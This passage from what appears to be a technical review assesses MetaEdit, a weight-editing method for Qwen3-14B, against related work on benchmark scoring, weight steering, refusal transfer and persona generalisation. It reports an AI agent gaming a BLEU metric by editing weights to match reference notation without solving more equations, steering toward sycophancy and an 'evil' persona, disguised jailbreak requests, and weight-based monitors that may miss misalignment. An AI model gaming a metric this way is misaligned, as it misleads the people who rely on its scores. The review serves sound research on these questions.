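The benchmark barely measures another part of the tool-use description, clarifying missing requirements. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, examined the multi-turn tasks and found that two of the four categories centre on a turn where essential information is missing. For example, a user might ask to buy shares without naming the company. By the benchmark's definition the model should ask, but the scorer skips that turn. The model therefore loses no marks for guessing there, but it fails the task if it asks a second question, because the scripted user never replies.

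When Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points in three categories. To test whether its decisions had also improved, they used 223 pairs of matching requests, one complete and one with information removed. They averaged how often the model acted on the complete request and how often it held back on the incomplete one, so always acting or always asking would score 50%. The added line changed this average by 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to +4.8. Telling Gemma-4-31B-it to ask first raised its average by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories.

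An edit could thus lower Qwen3-14B's multi-turn score by making it better at asking, or raise the score by making it more impulsive. The gain of eight conversations isn't enough to tell which change the edit made. Liu and Han have released a scorer that works on saved BFCL outputs, and running it on the edited model's answers would be an easy way to test this part of the description.

### Raising a score by changing notation

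A weight edit can also raise a score by changing how a model writes its answers. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent access to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and told it to improve the model's BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how many short sequences of symbols in an answer also appear in a reference answer, so a correct solution scores poorly if it uses different notation, for example by leaving out the braces that the references put around every subscript.

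The agent discovered this in three separate runs and edited the weights to match the reference notation. The largest edit changed 0.0084% of the weights, a much smaller share than MetaEdit changed. The researchers separately checked whether each solution was correct by substituting it into its equation, and did not show the agent these results. The table uses test problems that the agent had not seen.

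| Method | BLEU, second-order equations | BLEU, polynomial equations | Correct, second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.46 | 0.36 | 81% |
| Three weight edits | 0.57–0.60 | 0.63–0.89 | 76–83% |
| Notation instruction in the prompt | 0.45–0.46 | 0.31–0.33 | 72–74% |

BLEU rose by about a quarter to a third for second-order equations and roughly doubled for polynomial ones, but the model became no better at solving second-order equations. One run did this by changing only two rows of the embedding matrix, which holds the weights for individual tokens. After that edit, 28 of 50 polynomial answers in the development set matched the references exactly.

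Random edits of the same size in the same layers changed BLEU by less than 0.01 for every type of equation, so the agent had found a specific and effective direction. An edit can therefore beat both a random control and a prompt without adding any ability. Koltcov and colleagues also varied the strength of one edit. At 1.5 times the original strength, BLEU for second-order equations in the development set was still above its starting value, but correct solutions had fallen from 88% to 40%. MetaEdit's results cover only one strength.

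The outcome was different on a second task, naming the emotion in short comments, where the same model gave a valid label only 39% of the time. Weight edits raised its macro-F1, a measure of classification quality averaged over the emotions, from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45. An edit that only made the model answer with a valid label left the score at 0.10, so most of the gain came from choosing labels more accurately.

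MetaEdit's scores on non-live and live tasks stayed flat, so better-formed function calls are unlikely to explain the whole agentic gain. Correct format is also a legitimate part of using tools, unlike the choice of braces in a formula. But a scorer might reward or miss other things in agentic tasks, including how a model states its final answer. Liu and Han cite an audit of four tool-calling leaderboards, including BFCL, in which the automatic scorers disagreed with human judges 18.5% of the time. Having people judge the saved agentic answers without knowing which model wrote them would show whether the edited model completed more tasks.

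### Controls for the signed edits

A comparison with random edits matters because random changes to a large model sometimes help. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Changes that improved performance on a task were common near the original weights, especially in the larger models, but a change that helped one task often harmed another.

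Later work differs on how common and how meaningful these improvements are. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes testing 300 random changes to each of 18 models and keeping the 20 per model that scored best on one set of GSM8K problems. On average, only 20% of the chosen changes still helped on new problems, and in six models none did. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) argues that changing only the model's output scores for tokens recovers the same gains, so they need not come from specialised models near the original weights.

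Both papers involve choosing the best of many random changes. Chen and colleagues report one edit for each description, which makes a lucky result less likely, but they don't compare it with any random edit. A suitable control would move the same 2,089 rows by the same distances in random directions. If MetaEdit were no better than these random edits, it would have a one in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 of them (own arithmetic). Running only the agentic tasks would reduce the computation needed. A second set of random edits, on randomly chosen rows, would test whether the choice of rows matters.

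The maths and tool-use tests also omit the control that takes the gradient from the original Qwen3-14B. In the pruning tests, that control provided the best evidence that the Reader contributed to the result. A step against the original model's gradient might also double backtracking, in which case the Reader would be unnecessary for that edit.

Reversing the step would be another useful test, especially since refusals changed in the opposite direction to the first-order estimate in the pruning experiment. Adding 0.35 times the gradient should make the description less probable and, if the method works as intended, reduce backtracking and sub-goals. If both the original and reversed edits increased them, that would mean disturbing these rows is enough to change the style. If the reversed edit did better on tool use than the original, the code might have the wrong sign.

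Chen and colleagues don't report refusal rates for any model with a signed edit. Without the over-refusal control, the selection does not discourage changes to rows involved in refusing harmless requests. Running the prompts from the pruning experiment on these models would directly test whether the edits affect refusals.

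## Whether the effects reach beyond the target task

An edit meant to improve tool use might also change how Qwen3-14B refuses requests or solves equations. Researchers call this spread "generalisation", but they also use the word for several other results. A method can achieve one of these results without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Four claims called generalisation

To test the claim that a method can read unseen updates, meaning weight changes that played no part in its training, researchers need updates built from new items. They also need to check that the description depends on having the right update. The Reader reads unseen updates only weakly, and only for new items of familiar kinds. A harder test would use updates made differently, such as by full fine-tuning on thousands of documents.

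Another claim is that a method can change behaviour on a task without using examples of it. Evidence for this should include a comparison with random edits of the same size. Researchers also need to check every stage of preparation for close equivalents of the task, because a helper model may have been given examples of the same behaviour in a different form.

A behaviour transfers across situations when a model learns it from narrow examples and also shows it in settings unlike them. A model trained to refuse blunt requests for malware might also refuse the same request disguised as a story. A test of transfer must use settings that differ from the examples in subject, format or language. When researchers compare two methods, both should have an equally strong effect on the original examples, or the stronger edit will seem to transfer better.

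To apply the method to another model, researchers can either repeat the whole procedure on that model or add a finished edit taken from the first one. Transferring a finished edit is much harder. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) explains that a weight difference has meaning only relative to the weights it started from, so ordinary arithmetic with such differences doesn't work across different base models.

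The same paper found more agreement in what models learn. It fine-tuned six image-and-text models on eight tasks and measured how training changed the match between images and written prompts. Different models trained on the same task changed in fairly similar ways, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.23 for one model trained on different tasks. A description of a behaviour might therefore be useful for many models, even though the weight change that produces the behaviour is not.

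### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (ICLR 2026), Fierro and Roger developed contrastive weight steering to get broad changes in behaviour from narrow examples.

They first choose a trait, such as sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. They instruct the model to show the trait while it answers simple questions, then to show the opposite. They fine-tune one copy of the original model on each set of answers, using LoRA and leaving out the instructions. If θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the resulting weights, the direction for the trait is

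w = θ⁺ − θ⁻

and the steered model has the weights θ₀ + αw. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Kasliwal and colleagues' circuit method uses the same formula but allows only selected weights to change.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common. Suppose that one weight affects the length of answers and another affects agreement with the user. If the two fine-tunes change these weights by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the difference is (0, 2), which affects only agreement. If the opposite fine-tune's update were (2, −1) instead, the difference would be (1, 2) and some of the effect on length would remain.

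MetaEdit's signed edits have no such subtraction, so they keep any part of the gradient that all descriptions share. Preference Vectors, described in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), also use opposites. Each vector is the difference in weights between a model trained on human preferences and one trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed.

### Sycophancy, ethical choices and disguised requests

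Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with persona vectors, a form of activation steering. They tested sycophancy on questions further from the training examples than those in earlier evaluations of activation steering. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions, and weight steering worked better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone. Tone alone would be a poor measure of sycophancy, since a model can stop flattering users and still endorse their mistakes.

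They also built a small arithmetic task in which the user suggests an answer. The user is always right during training, so the model can get full marks by copying, but is always wrong in the test. Weight steering was again better than activation steering at reducing the effects of this training.

In a test of misalignment, a model was steered toward an "evil" persona and given multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical behaviour. When the model answered directly, the effect of activation steering carried over less well than that of weight steering. When it reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format. Activation steering also produced more answers that contradicted the model's reasoning.

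The refusal test starts with a model trained on GSM8K, where it never refuses a question. Fierro and Roger then tried to restore refusals using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions. They tested the resulting model on GSMDanger, which contains harmful questions phrased like school mathematics. An invented example is a plan for fraud written as a percentages exercise.

Weight steering worked as intended on these questions, while activation steering based on the same refusal data did not. But mixed training, which adds the refusal examples to the mathematics training, also generalised surprisingly far, so the test gives no clear reason to prefer weight steering to mixed training. Weight steering is more practical in one respect, because developers can apply it after training and adjust its strength without retraining.

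*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) identifies a structural difference between steering a model's weights and steering its activations. A layer adds its own result, F(x), to its input, x. Changing the layer's weights alters only F(x), while steering activations after the layer alters x and F(x) together. Each method can therefore produce some changes that the other can't, and the paper found that training both together worked better than training either alone. This difference could plausibly make the two methods generalise differently, but it doesn't predict which will transfer further.

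### Capability costs and the evidence from other models

Fierro and Roger report that weight steering could often change behaviour in new settings more strongly than activation steering could before general abilities suffered. When they applied it to a fine-tuned model, it partly reversed the sycophancy and loss of refusals that fine-tuning had caused, while preserving the gains on the task. But they checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which would miss excessive refusals or a failure to finish long solutions.

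They also acknowledge that their tasks are simple and controlled, that they tried only one activation-steering method, and that they did not test steering during training. They add that a direction built from recognisable bad behaviour may leave subtler forms of misalignment unchanged. But they put little effort into tuning the method, so better results may be possible.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested a restricted version on six models, editing only the multilayer perceptrons' output matrices. The table shows refusals of harmful prompts about crime, then refusals of harmless prompts. Before steering, no model refused more than 1.4% of the harmless prompts.

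| Model | Harmful prompts refused before steering | Activation steering | Restricted weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.2% | 84.6%, 25.0% | 86.0%, 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 44.4% | 65.4%, 48.6% | 84.0%, 10.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.4% | 75.2%, 47.2% | 87.4%, 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 31.6% | 87.2%, 49.6% | 77.6%, 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 32.8% | 86.0%, 22.2% | 71.4%, 3.4% |
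| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 34.8% | 90.2%, 68.0% | 83.0%, 3.0% |

Weight steering caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts than activation steering in every model, and more refusals of harmful prompts in the three Llama models. The comparison isn't entirely even, because activation steering used one general refusal direction while weight steering used examples from the category under test. With weight steering, the Llama models still refused a considerable share of harmless prompts, between one in ten and one in five.

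These results are good evidence that the recipe works on more than one model family. They don't test whether an edit made for one model works on another, because the researchers trained a new pair of copies for each model. The researchers also report that the unrestricted version did worse than the restricted one at similar rates of harmful refusals, so the table may make the original method look better than it is.

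Kasliwal and colleagues' circuit method gives better evidence of transfer to new situations. They trained on plain harmful prompts, then also tested on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 32.0% of these before editing and between 53.4% and 92.4% afterwards, depending on the category of harm used for the edit. Gemma-3-4B went from 0.0% to between 33.0% and 88.6%. Testing harmless requests written in the same style would show how much of the increase came from the models refusing because of the style.

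Refusal may transfer from one subject to another because refusals of different subjects use much of the same circuit. For Llama, the researchers selected 25,395 components for each category. On average, two categories shared about 73% of them, compared with the 20% expected from random selection (own arithmetic).

Side effects can also grow in a new setting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) applied 13 steering methods to Gemma-2-2B and changed the language of the prompts. The intended effect changed only modestly for most methods, but 11 of the 13 harmed instruction following more in the new language, and nine harmed fluency more.

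### Why adding weight changes might work

Fierro and Roger suggest that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a model responds almost linearly. If so, doubling a change doubles its effect, and the effects of two changes add up. Let f be some output of the model, such as the log-probability that it begins with a refusal. Adding αw then changes f by roughly

α[⟨∇f, θ⁺ − θ₀⟩ − ⟨∇f, θ⁻ − θ₀⟩]

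which is α times the difference between the effects of the two fine-tunes (own derivation). Both fine-tuned models can be tested directly, so researchers can confirm that each has learned its intended behaviour before subtracting.

Like any first-order estimate, this one gets worse for larger changes. Training also doesn't directly show how the combined model will behave, since neither copy ever has the weights θ₀ + αw. Even small changes in log-probability can change behaviour abruptly. If "Sorry" is slightly less likely than "Sure" as the first word, a tiny edit can turn a full answer into a refusal.

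Kasliwal and colleagues provide an indirect test by combining two circuit edits in Gemma-3-4B. Separately, the edits produced refusal rates of 88.2% for harmful sexual content and 53.0% for harmful health prompts. Combined, they produced rates of 82.2% and 39.6%, and refusals of harmless prompts fell to 1.6%, from about 6% with either edit alone. If both edits push toward refusal and their effects add, all three rates should have stayed the same or risen. But the researchers used a special rule to merge the edits neuron by neuron, so the result may reflect that rule as well as non-linear effects. In Llama-3.2-3B, refusal rates with the combined edits stayed within about two percentage points of those with the separate edits.

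The direction of a weight change can also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. With LoRA, the update lined up with a direction for misaligned behaviour 3.7 times as strongly as a random update would. With full fine-tuning, the update lined up with that direction about as strongly as ordinary controls did, and the sign was reversed.

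This result also matters for using weight directions to monitor training. Fierro and Roger compare a new update with an "evil" direction to detect emergent misalignment, without needing a prompt on which the model misbehaves. The similarity score distinguished harmful training from control training in most cases, but they call the evidence preliminary. If full fine-tuning changes the weights differently, a monitor built from LoRA updates could miss the misalignment it causes.

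The linear argument fits MetaEdit's signed edits better than its pruning. But a signed edit still uses only one gradient, whereas contrastive weight steering uses the results of two completed fine-tuning runs. *Policy Gradient Steering* cites work in which early gradient steps from training on a task already act as useful task directions, so a single step may be enough in principle. However, MetaEdit computes its step from a description of the task rather than from training on it.

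### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Ordinary fine-tuning can be used to measure a behaviour's transfer separately from its strength. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic in one subject, then tested them in others. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings to produce many models with weaker or stronger versions of each behaviour.

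They convert each rate of bad answers with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard normal curve below which that share of the curve lies. The converted rates fall close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gave unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would also give it on about 31% of home-repair questions. A second model that gave unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions would give it on about 54% of home-repair questions. The second model's behaviour would look more general, but both models would be on the same line, and the second would only have learned the behaviour more strongly.

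For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out when fitting the line were less reliable. The median R², a measure of predictive accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice.

Changing the LoRA rank or penalising large weights had little effect on the slope b, but restricting training to later layers had a larger one. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers instead of all layers reduced the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs, by a median of 0.28. A model could therefore learn the behaviour well in one subject with less of it transferring to other subjects.

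Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy spread almost completely to new subjects, whichever layers they trained. Changing the subject may therefore be an easy test of whether sycophancy transfers. Fierro and Roger's tests are harder when they also change the type of question, as in the arithmetic task with a user who is always wrong.

How far MetaEdit's edits spread might depend on which layers its rows come from, but Chen and colleagues do not report the layers. The pattern with depth may not apply to MetaEdit anyway, because the slope showed no consistent trend with depth when Mukherjee and colleagues steered activations instead of training weights.

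### What MetaEdit's tests cover

The table compares the evidence for MetaEdit with that for B-TAP, the pruning method of Orgad and colleagues, and contrastive weight steering.

| | MetaEdit | B-TAP | Contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material for each edit | A written description, plus fixed control sentences | Examples of the behaviour and of ordinary tasks | Narrow examples of a behaviour and its opposite |
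| Reading unseen updates | Free descriptions, seldom correct | Not part of the method | A similarity score for one known trait |
| Editing without task examples | Tested on refusals, mathematics and tool use | Needs examples of the behaviour, but not from the test set | Needs examples of the behaviour, but not from the test set |
| Transfer across situations | No direct test | Between kinds of harm, and between subjects of bad advice | From simple questions to new sycophancy tests, ethical choices and disguised requests |
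| Repeating the method on other models | One original model and one Reader | Models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families | Six Llama and Gemma models in a restricted version |
| Moving a finished edit to an unrelated model | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

MetaEdit needs no examples from the target task to make an edit, but the Reader may have trained on updates for similar behaviours. The catalogue of training behaviours has a category called "Reasoning Workflow", which could include habits such as setting sub-goals or checking intermediate results.

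A stricter test would be to remove every behaviour resembling the target from the catalogue, train a new Reader and repeat the edit. Relaxed refusal may already be a harder case than mathematics, because Chen and colleagues screened the catalogue for safety, which could have removed tendencies to help with dangerous requests.

Tests on the three kinds of target give little evidence about transfer across situations, since each description names roughly the behaviour that the tests then measure. Using a description of refusing malware requests and then testing the edited model on hate speech would be closer to B-TAP's experiments. Testing the safety edit on disguised requests and in other languages would also help, provided the tests included harmless prompts of the same kind.

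With little extra work, researchers could also test the existing mathematics edit on tool use and the tool-use edit on mathematics. If both edits improved both tasks, the Reader's gradient might be making the model work more carefully in general. Random edits of the same size would still be needed as a control.

Each original model needs its own Reader. Researchers couldn't directly add Qwen3-14B's gradient to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, because Qwen's layers pass on lists of 5,120 numbers and Llama's pass on lists of 4,096.

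Versions of Qwen3-14B that other developers have fine-tuned are an easier case because their weights still correspond to the Reader's. Researchers could apply an existing signed edit to them directly, much as Fierro and Roger add their directions to fine-tuned models. If the edit kept its effect on several such versions, one Reader could work for a group of related models.
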